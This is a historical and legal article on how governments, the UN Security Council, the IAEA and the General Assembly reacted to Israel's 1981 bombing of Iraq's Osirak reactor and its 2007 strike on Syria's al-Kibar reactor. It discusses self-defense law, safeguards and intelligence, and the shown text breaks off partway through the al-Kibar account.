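# World reactions to the Israeli strikes on the Osirak (1981) and al-Kibar (2007) reactors

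## The ban on force, self-defense and nuclear inspections

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, and the United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria had been secretly building at al-Kibar, in the east of the country, and the Council never debated the attack. Both strikes aimed to keep a hostile government from getting nuclear weapons. In *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks (2015) examined the factual differences between the two cases and found that they do not seem to fully explain the different reactions. Judging what does explain them requires some law on the use of force, some knowledge of how nuclear inspections work, and a little reactor physics.

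### When a state may use force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the organization's founding treaty of 1945, requires member states to refrain from the threat or use of force against the territory or political independence of any state. Lawyers accept two exceptions, for force authorized by the Security Council and for self-defense. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state that uses this right must report to the Council immediately.

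Neither Iraq in 1981 nor Syria in 2007 had just attacked Israel, so any claim of self-defense had to rest on a right to act before an attack. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 51 allows this. The prominent international lawyers Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup read its phrase "if an armed attack occurs" literally. They argue partly on practical grounds that a clear rule is easier to enforce than a vague one, and that if both sides may strike first, each has a reason to do so before the other does. Their opponents stress the word "inherent", which they take to mean that the drafters kept the right of self-defense as it stood before 1945, when it already covered imminent attacks. Deeks regards the literal reading as a minority view today. The view that a state may attack on its own to stop a distant threat is also a minority one.

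The evidence for the older right comes largely from a dispute over the steamboat *Caroline*. In December 1837 the boat was carrying men and supplies from the American side of the Niagara River to an island held by rebels against British rule in Canada. On the night of 29 December British and Canadian troops crossed the river, boarded the boat at its American mooring, set it on fire and sent it toward the falls. An American, Amos Durfee, died in the raid. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later wrote that Britain must show a necessity of self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its troops had done nothing excessive. Britain had to prove that a warning would have been useless, that the troops could not wait for daylight, and that seizing the boat would not have been enough.

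The Caroline test, as lawyers now call it, has critics. *"Sinking" the Caroline* (2003), a comment in the San Diego International Law Journal, argues that the two governments were smoothing over a dispute to avoid a war and never agreed on a rule about imminence. The political scientist Michael Doyle, whom Deeks cites, points out that almost no use of force in history would pass the test. These objections to the test's origins and strictness are fair, but they weaken its present standing less, because the tribunals at Nuremberg and Tokyo relied on it. In 2004 a High-Level Panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General also accepted that a state may act first if the attack is imminent, nothing else would deflect it and the response is proportionate.

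The test is part of customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states generally do out of a sense of legal obligation. State practice does not create custom without that sense, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. Lawyers therefore still argue over what governments said after the two strikes and whether silence can count.

### How early is too early

In this hypothetical example, a state called Westria starts building a reactor, and its neighbor Norland fears it will lead to a bomb. The dates below are invented, but the order of events is realistic.

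| Year | Events in Westria | A strike by Norland at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Builders lay the reactor's foundations | Preventive |
| 4 | Operators load the fuel and start the reactor | Preventive |
| 6 | Chemists have separated enough plutonium for one bomb | Preventive |
| 9 | Westria has warheads, and Norland learns of orders to attack within weeks | Pre-emptive |
| 9, some weeks later | Crews prepare to launch missiles at Norland | Anticipatory |

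This section uses Deeks's labels. Anticipatory self-defense requires a state to be virtually certain who will attack, when and where. Pre-emptive self-defense requires it to have good reason to think that a particular course of action will soon turn into an attack. A preventive strike responds to a serious future danger when the time and place of the attack cannot be known.

Other writers use the terms differently. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Actions in Syria and the Outer Limits of Self-Defence* (2025), Nicholas Tsagourias, a professor of international law, uses "pre-emptive" for a strike against a missile about to be launched. Laura Magi avoids the word in *The Challenge to Jus ad Bellum* (2022), a study of the use of force against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear programs, because it causes so much confusion. From here on, "pre-emptive" refers to a strike against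 an attack believed to be about to happen, whether in minutes or in weeks, and "preventive" refers to any earlier strike.

Scholars often treat Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt's air force as a strike made when an attack on Israel was close. Egypt had massed troops on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran, and Israel met little criticism at the UN. The Osirak strike came at a much earlier stage of a possible threat. According to Deeks, one reason for the outcry in 1981 was that governments did not believe Iraq's program had become a tangible threat to use force, let alone a threat of imminent attack.

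Some governments and lawyers want to broaden the meaning of "imminent" so that it depends on more than timing. The Bethlehem Principles, written with attacks by non-state groups in mind and adopted by the United Kingdom, Australia and the United States, list factors that include the probability and likely scale of the attack and whether stopping it later would cause more injury and damage. Another version would let a state use its last opportunity to act against an enemy that has both the intent and the capacity to attack. In Deeks's example, a state might bomb a weapons store if it had concrete intelligence that the owner was about to give nuclear weapons to terrorists, but not if it had only a general worry that this could happen someday.

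On this approach, Norland does not have to wait for the launch crews in year nine. A strike in year four is much harder to defend, since Westria then has no weapon and no known plan to attack. Terry Gill, a professor of military law, objects in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that a right to use force against attacks that might come at some unknown time would make self-defense almost the same as preventive war. Gill would require at least persuasive evidence that the enemy will soon be capable of a serious attack and has taken concrete steps toward one, and that no other way of stopping it would work.

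### What the UN and the IAEA can do

A government that fears a distant threat can lawfully ask the Security Council to act. The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others that serve two-year terms. Under Article 39, it determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then condemn the state responsible, which by itself does little more than harm that state's reputation. It may also impose sanctions under Article 41, such as cutting trade, transport links or diplomatic relations, and all UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. If sanctions would not be enough, Article 42 permits military action.

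A Security Council decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting "no" unless the matter is procedural. In practice, an abstention does not block a resolution, so a permanent member can let a criticism of its ally pass without voting for it. Any UN member may bring a dispute to the Council under Article 35, and the Council treats the adoption of its agenda as procedural, so one permanent member cannot prevent a debate alone. If the Council holds no debate on an attack, either nobody pressed for one or too few members wanted it.

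Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly can discuss almost anything within the scope of the Charter, and it makes non-binding recommendations on peace and security by a two-thirds majority. Under the Charter's text, it must refer questions that need action to the Security Council, and it may not make recommendations on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it.

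The third forum is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which inspects nuclear sites. Its Board of 35 governments settles most questions by simple majority, again without a veto. Under the IAEA Statute, the Board's main powers concern states that break the inspection rules. It reports them to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly, and it can curtail the agency's assistance to them. The agency's General Conference, where all members sit, can suspend a member that has persistently violated the Statute, by a two-thirds vote on the Board's recommendation. The Statute has no clause on bombing a reactor, so governments that want to penalize an attacker have to argue from its general wording.

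On 9 June 2011, the IAEA Board found that Syria had broken its obligations by building the al-Kibar reactor in secret, and referred the case to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against the resolution but could not block it, because the Board decides by majority vote. Each could veto action in the Security Council, however, and the Carnegie Endowment (2011) concluded that the Council would not act.

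### Declared and hidden reactors

The rules that Syria broke come from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other parties promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In return, they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and the nuclear-weapon states undertake to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. A party may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Iraq and Syria had both joined as states without nuclear weapons, while Israel has never joined.

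Safeguards are the checks that keep the non-weapon states to their promise. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes a yearly cycle in which the agency's staff collect what information they can about a state, compare it with the state's own declarations, plan and carry out inspections, and conclude whether the state is keeping its commitments. Much of the work is accountancy. Inspectors verify the state's records of its nuclear material and use cameras and tamper-proof seals to monitor the material between visits.

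Accountancy is good at detecting the diversion of declared nuclear material but poor at finding undeclared facilities. In 1997 the IAEA therefore approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives its inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force that year. The agency could conclude for only 75 of them that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use.

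The NPT entitles a state to have a declared reactor under inspection, and anyone who suspects a weapons program must show an intention that the state denies. A state that hides a reactor, however, breaks the rules as soon as it fails to report it as required by Code 3.1, part of the detailed arrangements that accompany a safeguards agreement. The original version of the code required a state to provide design information no later than 180 days before nuclear material first arrived at a plant. The modified version requires it as soon as the government decides to build. The IAEA Board's 2011 resolution on Syria rested on the undeclared construction and the missing design information, so the Board did not need to prove that Syria had decided to make a bomb.

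The case stayed open for fifteen years. In September 2026, after Syria's new government had let inspectors in, the Board declared that the country was no longer in non-compliance (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). By then, inspectors had watched 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal being unearthed at a previously undeclared site. AP reported that 55 tonnes of it were in the form of fuel rods.

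### Plutonium and the fuel-loading deadline

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238. The rest is almost all uranium-235, whose atoms split in a chain reaction and release neutrons. In a running reactor, uranium-238 atoms absorb some of those neutrons and change over several days into plutonium-239, which can be used in bombs. The plutonium stays in the used fuel until chemists dissolve the rods and separate it, a step called reprocessing. Highly enriched uranium fuel contains little uranium-238, but operators can place natural uranium around the core and make plutonium in it.

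As a rule of thumb, a reactor that runs on natural uranium makes about one gram of plutonium per day for each megawatt of heat. If Westria's reactor gives off 25 megawatts and runs for 300 days a year, it makes 25 × 300 = 7,500 grams a year, or 7.5 kilograms, which is close to the IAEA's benchmark of eight kilograms for a first bomb.

The same process makes the reactor dangerous to bomb. Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive, but the fragments of split atoms, such as iodine-131 and cesium-137, are intensely radioactive and build up in the fuel as the reactor runs. Bombing a reactor that has been running for months could therefore spread radioactive material over towns downwind, a risk that an attack before start-up avoids. The danger begins with the chain reaction, but an outsider cannot count on learning the exact day of start-up, so an attacker who wants to avoid contamination will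 treat fuel loading, the last big step before it, as the deadline. According to information that the IAEA received in 2008 and summarized in its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the al-Kibar reactor was not yet operational and contained no nuclear material.

For Norland the deadline falls in year four, but an attack by Westria becomes imminent, even by a generous definition, only in year nine. The safest time to bomb is therefore five years too early to count as lawful self-defense. It is also when Norland knows least, because the reactor has made no plutonium and, if Westria has declared it, everything visible is consistent with peaceful use. The law professor Matthew Waxman, whom Deeks quotes, defends the requirement of imminence partly because waiting tends to reveal an adversary's real intentions and so makes mistakes less likely. But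 once a reactor has started up, each month of waiting adds to the possible fallout.

The High-Level Panel of 2004 considered this argument, that an early strike may do less harm because it avoids radioactive fallout. It concluded that a state with good evidence should take it to the Security Council, and that if the Council refuses to authorize force, the threat is by definition distant enough to leave time for negotiation, deterrence and containment. The Bethlehem Principles are slightly more favorable to Norland, since one of their factors is the harm that a later strike would do, though the low probability and remoteness of any attack in year four would still count heavily against it. The panel is right that time remains for diplomacy after the reactor is fueled, but Norland would lose the chance to bomb it without contamination, and the Council may not help with that. Tsagourias, writing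 about Israel's strikes on Syrian weapons depots in December 2024, thought Israel could have taken its case to the Council first, but conceded that the request would probably have been futile.

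## Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak and the Security Council's condemnation

### The reactor and the raid

Iraq bought Osirak from France under agreements of 1975 and 1976. At the UN Security Council's *2280th Meeting* (1981), the first on the raid, Israel's ambassador Yehuda Blum said that Iraq had first tried, in 1974, to buy a 500-megawatt reactor of a type developed mainly to make plutonium for weapons. Iraq did not get that reactor and settled for Osirak, a research reactor with an output of 70 megawatts by Blum's figure. Osirak was copied from a reactor that French scientists used at Saclay to irradiate materials and make radioisotopes. The purchase included a smaller reactor, also copied from one at Saclay.

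Outsiders worried most about Osirak's fuel. The reactor needed uranium enriched to 93 percent, which is suitable for a bomb, and France had agreed to supply about 80 kilograms. According to Blum, France tried in 1979 to persuade Iraq to accept a much lower grade, but Iraq held France to the original deal. Iraq also bought laboratories for work on used fuel, including a "hot cell", a shielded room in which chemists can separate plutonium.

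IAEA safeguards covered all of this. Iraq had ratified the NPT in 1969 and signed a safeguards agreement in 1972. Inspectors last visited in January 1981 and accounted for all the nuclear material on the site, including the fuel France had delivered by then.

Israeli aircraft struck at 6:37 p.m. Baghdad time on Sunday, 7 June. Iraq's foreign minister, Saadoun Hammadi, spoke of "many civilian casualties". The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), an article on declassified American files, gives the death toll as at least ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian.

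The Government of Israel's *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981) said that Israel had chosen a Sunday for the strike because the 100 to 150 foreign experts at the reactor would be away on the Christian day of rest. It said this assumption had proved correct and "no foreign experts were hurt". In fact, a French engineer had died in the bombing, and France sent condolences to his family and colleagues. Four days after the letter, Blum told the UN Security Council that Israel had been right to assume the workers would have left, but he no longer claimed that no foreign experts had been hurt, and he expressed regret for a "minimal" loss of life.

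### Israel's case and the replies to it

The Council debated the raid over nine meetings between 12 and 19 June. More than thirty governments outside the Council, including Syria, asked to take part. Blum argued that Iraq was building a bomb to use on Israel, that the reactor was weeks from start-up, that Israel had taken care to spare lives, and that Article 51 therefore covered the raid.

Blum's evidence for a bomb program included Iraqi statements. He quoted Saddam Hussein as saying in 1975 that Iraq's purchase of nuclear technology was the first Arab attempt at nuclear armament, and a senior member of the regime as saying in 1977 that "the Arabs must get an atom bomb". Other items were weaker. An Iraqi minister had written after the raid that Israel knew its "real and decisive danger" came from Iraq. Blum took this as removing any doubt about the bomb, but a minister in a country with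 no bomb program could have made the same boast.

The technical evidence was more serious. Blum asked why a country so rich in oil, with no commercial nuclear power program, wanted weapons-grade fuel and a plutonium laboratory. He said Iraq could divert the reactor's fresh fuel to make three or four bombs, or use the reactor to make enough plutonium for one bomb a year. Either route, he said, would have given Iraq a weapons capability by the mid-1980s. His fuel estimate is sound, since the full supply of 80 kilograms of uranium at 93 percent enrichment would have contained about 74 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about three bombs at the IAEA's benchmark of 25 kilograms for a first bomb.

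France's ambassador, Jacques Leprette, replied at the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981) that inspectors would notice missing fuel, that France timed its deliveries to the reactor's needs alone, and that the uranium became unsuitable for explosives once the reactor began to irradiate it. To make plutonium, he said, Iraq would have to rebuild the installation and handle several tons of dangerously radioactive material, and somebody would find out before it succeeded. He called it absurd to buy such a reactor for a bomb when there were simpler ways to make one, such as centrifuges or a reactor running on natural uranium.

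France was defending its own sale, and the last of these arguments is its weakest, because if Blum was right about 1974, Iraq had already tried one of the simpler ways and failed. The United States also privately suspected Iraq's motives. The Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*, by Giordana Pulcini and Or Rabinowitz, reports that in July 1979 American diplomats told Italy, another of Iraq's suppliers, that they strongly believed Iraq was seeking a nuclear capability. But the British ambassador, Sir Anthony Parsons, told the Council that his government did not believe Iraq could manufacture fissile material for weapons, and the files described by The Independent strongly suggest that the Europeans building the reactor had quietly contained Iraq's ambitions. Israel was probably right that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb, but it was wrong, or at least far too confident,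 about how much Osirak could help him get one while French staff and IAEA inspectors were there.

Israel argued that it had to strike before the reactor started up, which it had learned would happen at the beginning of either July or September 1981. After that the reactor would be "hot", and bombing it would spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. Blum said the fallout would have grievously harmed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands. He said Israel had not bombed two smaller research reactors for the same reason, since they were already running.

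The danger was real, though Blum did not calculate its size, and the main replies did not depend on it. Uganda's ambassador, Olara Otunnu, applied the Caroline test. He pointed out that Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, and the commander of its air force had both described months of planning and rehearsal, which was hard to reconcile with a necessity leaving "no moment for deliberation". Parsons also drew on the test and found no instant or overwhelming necessity. Japan's ambassador thought Israel should have taken its suspicions to the IAEA. Blum replied that Israel had spent years asking the suppliers to stop, in public and in private, and that the work had only sped up.

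Israel received some credit for striking on a Sunday. At the UN Security Council's *2283rd Meeting* (1981), Ireland's ambassador, Noel Dorr, acknowledged that Israel had tried to limit casualties, but he still deplored the Iraqi and French deaths. Such care bears on how a state carries out an attack but does not give it the right to attack.

Blum cited Article 51 and several law books to support Israel's claim of self-defence. His best-known authority was Sir Humphrey Waldock, then President of the International Court of Justice, who had argued in a 1952 lecture that making a state wait for a first and perhaps fatal blow would be "a travesty of the purposes of the Charter". On the last day, Iraq's delegate, Mr. al-Qaysi, objected that the quotation was cut. After checking, Blum expressed regret in the Government of Israel's *Letter dated 29 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*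 (1981) that the quotation "as supplied to me, was not complete", but complained that al-Qaysi had also left out a relevant sentence. The cut mattered because Israel was claiming a much broader right than Waldock had defended. Waldock was discussing an attack that had become manifestly imminent after the United Nations had failed to deal with it, and he tied his argument to the strict doctrine of the *Caroline*.

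Spain's ambassador read Article 51 literally and denied that the Charter allowed any preventive action. Dorr's argument did not depend on this reading. He noted that Israel wanted self-defense to include imminent attack, but that its case went further. Israel assumed that Iraq would secretly develop a bomb within three to five years, despite evidence to the contrary. It also assumed that Iraq would use the bomb, although the explosion would also kill Arabs in the West Bank, Jordan and Lebanon. From this, Israel concluded that it could strike at once. Even if both assumptions were true, Dorr argued, this would allow self-defense against "all possible future dangers, subjectively assessed".

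Dorr then asked whether, if Israel could bomb Iraq to stop it from getting nuclear weapons, Iraq could bomb Israel, which many believed had them already. One head of government had just made that argument, and Dorr said it was not easy to refute. He also recalled at least three occasions since 1945 when a state must have been strongly tempted to strike a rival about to acquire nuclear weapons, but had held back. Dorr's speech did more damage to Israel's legal case than any other, because he acknowledged Israel's fears and accepted several of its premises but still reached the same conclusion.

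### The Begin doctrine

Israel ended its announcement of 8 June by promising that it would under no circumstances "allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against our people", the first wording of what became the Begin doctrine. According to Hammadi, Begin told a press conference two days later that Israel would do all it could to destroy the reactor again if Iraq rebuilt it.

The promise changed the debate because Israel was now asking other governments to accept a rule that it alone would apply, rather than to overlook a single raid as a desperate exception. Dorr gave this as a reason why the Council "must now pronounce itself clearly". Miljan Komatina, the ambassador of Yugoslavia, a leading member of the non-aligned movement, warned that no country would be safe if the Council endorsed the argument even partly. China's delegate said that Israel would be free to bomb any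 factory in any country that it imagined to be working against it.

Otunnu argued that leaving the raid unpunished would condemn the whole third world to permanent scientific and technological underdevelopment. He also asked what would stop some future leader under electoral pressure from bombing a neighbor's "nuclear yard" to impress voters. Israel was due to hold a general election on 30 June.

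Hammadi spoke more about Israel's arsenal than about Osirak. He discussed the history of the Dimona reactor in the Negev desert, the highly enriched uranium missing from a plant in Pennsylvania, and the 200 tons of natural uranium that had disappeared with a cargo ship. He said Israel had attacked to hide its own bombs and to keep the Arabs from acquiring modern science. The Soviet ambassador, Oleg Troyanovsky, put much of the blame on the United States, saying that Begin would not have dared to act without encouragement from Washington. He also compared Israel's legal arguments to those of a state that had carried out repeated "pre-emptive strikes" in the 1930s.

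Some people suspected that Western governments were privately pleased, a suspicion that Dorr and Parsons both raised in order to deny. Parsons quoted Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, who had called the raid a grave breach of international law and said she would have condemned a similar attack on Israel just as totally. The Jewish Chronicle's *Israel's raid on Osirak* did find comments in British files that showed thinly veiled respect for the pilots' daring, though it also reports that Israel's traditional friends were furious. These sources give little reason to think the British condemnation was a pretense.

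### How the sanctions dropped out

Hammadi had asked for mandatory sanctions under Chapter VII of the Charter as well as a condemnation. In particular, he wanted the Council to require every state, "especially the United States", to stop military aid to Israel that might encourage further aggression. The Soviet Union, East Germany and Uganda supported sanctions, but the United States could veto them.

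According to a summary in the University of Maryland's *The Osirak Air Raid*, a collection of government documents, President Reagan approved a strategy proposed by Secretary of State Alexander Haig on 12 June, the day the debate opened. The United States would condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment".

Britain and France also sought a resolution without sanctions. Leprette asked the Council to condemn the attack, appeal to Israel not to repeat it, and call for reparation. Parsons endorsed all three requests, and Dorr doubted that sanctions would be wise. According to papers quoted by The Jewish Chronicle, a Foreign Office official advised Thatcher that it was right to avoid sanctions because the Americans would not otherwise support the resolution, and that their support would have "real impact on Israel". Western diplomats persuaded Iraq and its Arab allies not to press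 for tough economic sanctions, and the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, negotiated the final wording with Hammadi.

Iraq gave up a text that the United States would certainly have vetoed and in return received an American vote against Israel. The United States avoided a veto that would have angered Arab governments, whose cooperation it wanted against the Soviet Union and in negotiations with Israel. In an analysis of 1 July, the CIA (1981) judged that the raid had badly damaged Washington's ability to secure either.

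At the vote on 19 June, Kirkpatrick told the UN Security Council (1981) that the United States judged the raid a violation of the Charter because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means of settling the dispute. This was a narrower objection than Spain's, and Kirkpatrick did not say that a state must always wait for an armed attack before using force.

### Resolution 487

All fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted for *Resolution 487* (1981). In the preamble, the Council recalled the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. It also noted that Iraq had accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities, that the agency had found these safeguards satisfactory, and that Israel had not joined the NPT.

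| Paragraph | What the Council did | Who had asked for it or argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter and the norms of international conduct | Iraq, France, Britain, Ireland, the Soviet Union and many others |
| 2 | Called on Israel to refrain from any such acts or threats in future | France, with British support |
| 3 | Considered the attack a serious threat to the entire safeguards regime | The head of the IAEA, followed by Britain, France and Japan |
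| 4 | Recognized the right of Iraq and all other states to peaceful nuclear programs | Iraq, Spain and Ireland |
| 5 | Called on Israel urgently to put its nuclear facilities under safeguards | Iraq, which had wanted the Council to "demand" it |
| 6 | Considered Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress" for the destruction | France, Spain and, in principle, Ireland |
| 7 | Asked the Secretary-General to report regularly on how states carried out the resolution | A usual provision |

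The resolution's second paragraph responded to the Begin doctrine by covering threats as well as attacks. The fifth gave Iraq some of what it wanted on Dimona, which Israel has never opened to safeguards. Dorr had predicted that Israel was unlikely to comply on redress, and the Council did not set an amount or name a body to assess one.

The resolution does not use the words "aggression" or "self-defense". Iraq, Spain, China, the Soviet Union and Uganda had all called the raid "aggression", a term that appears in Article 39 and can lead to sanctions, but the Council called it a "military attack". The members plainly rejected Israel's claim of self-defense, since an act of lawful self-defense would not violate the Charter, but they did not say why. Spain could vote for paragraph 1 because Iraq had not attacked, Britain because there was also no overwhelming necessity, and the United States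 because Israel had not exhausted diplomacy. The resolution is therefore very strong evidence that governments thought this raid unlawful. It is weaker evidence about whether a state may ever strike first, because the fifteen members did not agree on that question and did not have to settle it to condemn the raid.

### What the United States did to Israel

Outside the Council, the United States took mild measures, milder than some in Washington wanted. Israel had used American F-16s, which it had agreed to use against its neighbors only in legitimate self-defense. *Israeli Strike* (Kimmitt, 1981), a White House memorandum of 11 June, set out the legal consequences. Under the Arms Export Control Act, a substantial violation of such an agreement meant an end to military sales credits and deliveries, and the administration had to report to Congress promptly if a violation *might* have occurred.

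Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger wanted to stop all military aid to Israel, but Haig and National Security Advisor Richard Allen opposed him, and the officials settled on delaying four F-16s. Haig described the argument to Israel's ambassador, who reported it in *Telegram from Washington embassy to Foreign Office* (Israeli Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 1981). Troyanovsky told the Council that the delay was an empty gesture because Israel had already received 53 of the aircraft.

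On 15 June Allen advised Reagan that the administration did not have to decide whether Israel had broken American law, and should treat the matter as a political question. The mood had also softened because the strike should not have come as a surprise. According to the Wilson Center, officials were discovering that Israel had clearly indicated to the Carter administration that it meant to strike, and that nobody had passed on the warning properly.

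The number of suspended aircraft grew to sixteen over the summer, after an Israeli air raid on Beirut that Lebanese officials said had killed 300 civilians. Haig released the aircraft in August. He told reporters that "it wasn't necessary to make a legal judgment" and that the delay had expressed American discomfort, according to *Reagan allows delivery of fighters to Israel*. Earlier that summer, he had insisted that the United States had condemned the Osirak raid without judging whether Israel acted in self-defense, according to the JTA's *Haig*.

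This is hard to reconcile with the vote of 19 June, when the United States joined in finding a clear violation of the Charter. It could not consistently do so if the raid might have been lawful self-defense. The most likely explanation is the arms law. A public finding against Israel under that law could have forced Reagan to cut off aid, which he did not want to do, whereas the Security Council vote had no automatic effect.

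### The IAEA and the General Assembly

The IAEA reacted first. On 9 June its Director General, the Swedish physicist Sigvard Eklund, told the agency's Board that inspectors had found no Iraqi activity contrary to the NPT. He said that Israel, which was not party to the treaty, had evidently not trusted their findings, and that one could only conclude it had also attacked the safeguards regime. He could not recall a more serious question in his long time at the agency. Many delegates read his remarks to the Security Council.

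The inspectors' findings carried weight but did not fully answer Israel's argument, which rested on fear about the future. Inspectors could report that Iraq had diverted nothing so far, but they could not certify what it would do in five years. Dorr conceded that the safeguards system was not foolproof and thought governments should examine it and strengthen it if defective. He found it harder to accept a challenge that came "by armed attack" from a country that had itself stayed outside the system.

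On 12 June, a week before the Council voted, the IAEA's Board of Governors passed a resolution by 29 votes to 2, with 3 abstentions. The text, reproduced in the agency's *Telegram dated 12 June 1981 from the Director-General* (1981), goes further than Resolution 487 in several respects. The Board strongly condemned Israel for a "premeditated and unjustified attack", recommended that the General Conference suspend technical assistance to Israel and consider suspending its rights of membership, and urged members to send emergency help to Iraq. The United States had no veto on the Board, so it could not limit the agency's response to condemnation.

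In September 1981 the American delegation went to the General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with orders to object vigorously to any vote on ending technical aid to Israel, but the Conference ended it anyway. A year later the Conference rejected the credentials that the Israeli delegation needed to take part. The American delegation walked out, and the United States withdrew from the agency's work. According to the Wilson Center, the United States returned in February 1983, once Israel's status was clear, because it had no other safeguards system to use. The raid thus damaged the inspection regime more through this dispute than through any state's decision to leave the NPT.

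On 13 November 1981 the General Assembly condemned Israel for an act of aggression and demanded compensation for Iraq. The vote was 109 to 2, with 34 abstentions, and only Israel and the United States voted against. Five months earlier the United States had voted for the Security Council's condemnation, which avoided the word "aggression" and imposed no penalties. In 1982 the Assembly asked for an expert study of the attack's consequences, which the Secretary-General presented in 1983. None of this was binding, but it kept the raid on the UN's agenda for more than two years.

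### What the raid did to Iraq's program

The Gulf War of 1991 improved the raid's reputation, especially in Washington. Iraq had invaded Kuwait the previous August, and an American-led coalition drove it out without fearing an Iraqi atomic bomb. Richard Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, afterwards gave David Ivry, the Israeli air force commander in 1981, a satellite photograph of the wrecked reactor, with a handwritten note thanking him for making the American task much easier. Strategists came to treat the raid as a possible model for preventive strikes, and Ford examined it as one in a paper for a US Air Force research institute.

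But the war also let UN inspectors into Iraq, and their findings cast doubt on this view. Iraq had spent most of the 1980s on a large secret program to enrich uranium. Its main method, which used powerful magnets to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238, needed neither a reactor nor French help. Inspectors who had visited Iraq's declared sites throughout the decade had missed the program.

The main dispute is whether the raid caused this program. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it largely did. Drawing on testimony from Iraqi scientists, she argued that Iraq was drifting toward a weapons option before 1981 but had no organized weapons program, and that the attack persuaded Saddam Hussein to start one in secret and give it substantial resources. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who had defected to the United States,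 told CNN in 2003 that the effort grew from about 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Hamza's former colleagues have challenged his reliability, so his figures are best taken as a rough indication of scale. The documents in The Independent also support the view that the raid spurred the program, though the newspaper says only that the attack may have encouraged Saddam Hussein to step up his pursuit of nuclear weapons.

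Defenders of the raid can reply that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb in any case and would have enriched uranium as well as running Osirak. *Operation Opera*, from the Jewish Virtual Library, states that Iraq later proved to have been within a year of obtaining nuclear weapons. This is weaker support for the raid than it looks, because estimates that short come from discoveries made after the 1991 war and describe the secret program a decade after Israel destroyed the reactor. According to the same account, some estimates in 1981 had put Iraq five to ten years from a weapon and others a year or two.

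Braut-Hegghammer accepts that the raid pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, and Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Blum had predicted that Iraq would have one by the mid-1980s if Osirak survived. By that estimate, the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by at least five years, but only if Iraq could have diverted the fuel or made plutonium with French technicians and IAEA inspectors on the site. If it could not, the raid delayed very little, and Iraqi scientists who might have spent the decade under inspection at Osirak spent it enriching uranium without inspection.

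## Israel's 2007 strike on al-Kibar and the muted response

### Finding the reactor

Inspectors had visited Osirak and counted its fuel, but Syria told the IAEA nothing about al-Kibar, so American and Israeli intelligence officers had to identify the building themselves. Officials described the American side of the search to reporters on 24 April 2008, in the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008).

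They said North Korean nuclear specialists had probably begun working with senior Syrians by 1997. American analysts learned of the contacts in 2001, judged by 2003 that the cooperation was probably nuclear, and in 2005 heard of a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region of eastern Syria. They searched satellite images of the region and found a large building near the Euphrates, but could not tell what it was for. The Syrians had hidden its outline behind thin outer walls and a false roof, and it had none of the heavy power supply, ventilation or cooling equipment that usually makes a reactor recognizable.

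In the spring of 2007 the analysts obtained dozens of handheld photographs taken inside and outside the building, some before the outer walls went up. They matched the windows, doors and ducts in the photographs to the satellite images. How the photographs left Syria is less certain. *Israeli Airstrike in Syria* (Weitz 2007), a survey of press reports and official reactions, cites an ABC News story that Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, had a spy in the facility. In another version, Israeli agents copied pictures from the laptop of a Syrian official traveling in Europe.

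The photographs showed a reactor much like North Korea's at Yongbyon, which is cooled by carbon dioxide and uses graphite to slow neutrons. The graphite allows the reactor to run on natural uranium, so its owner needs no enriched fuel from a foreign supplier. In 1981 France's ambassador had called a natural-uranium reactor a simpler route to a bomb than Osirak. Only North Korea had built gas-cooled graphite reactors in the previous 35 years. Al-Kibar had no power lines, and the American officials thought it less suitable for research than facilities Syria had already made public.

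Michael Hayden, the CIA director, later said the al-Kibar reactor could have made enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. The Yongbyon reactor gives off about as much heat as the hypothetical Westrian one. A reactor of that size can make enough plutonium for roughly one bomb a year by the IAEA's benchmark, and for two only if the designers could use less plutonium in each.

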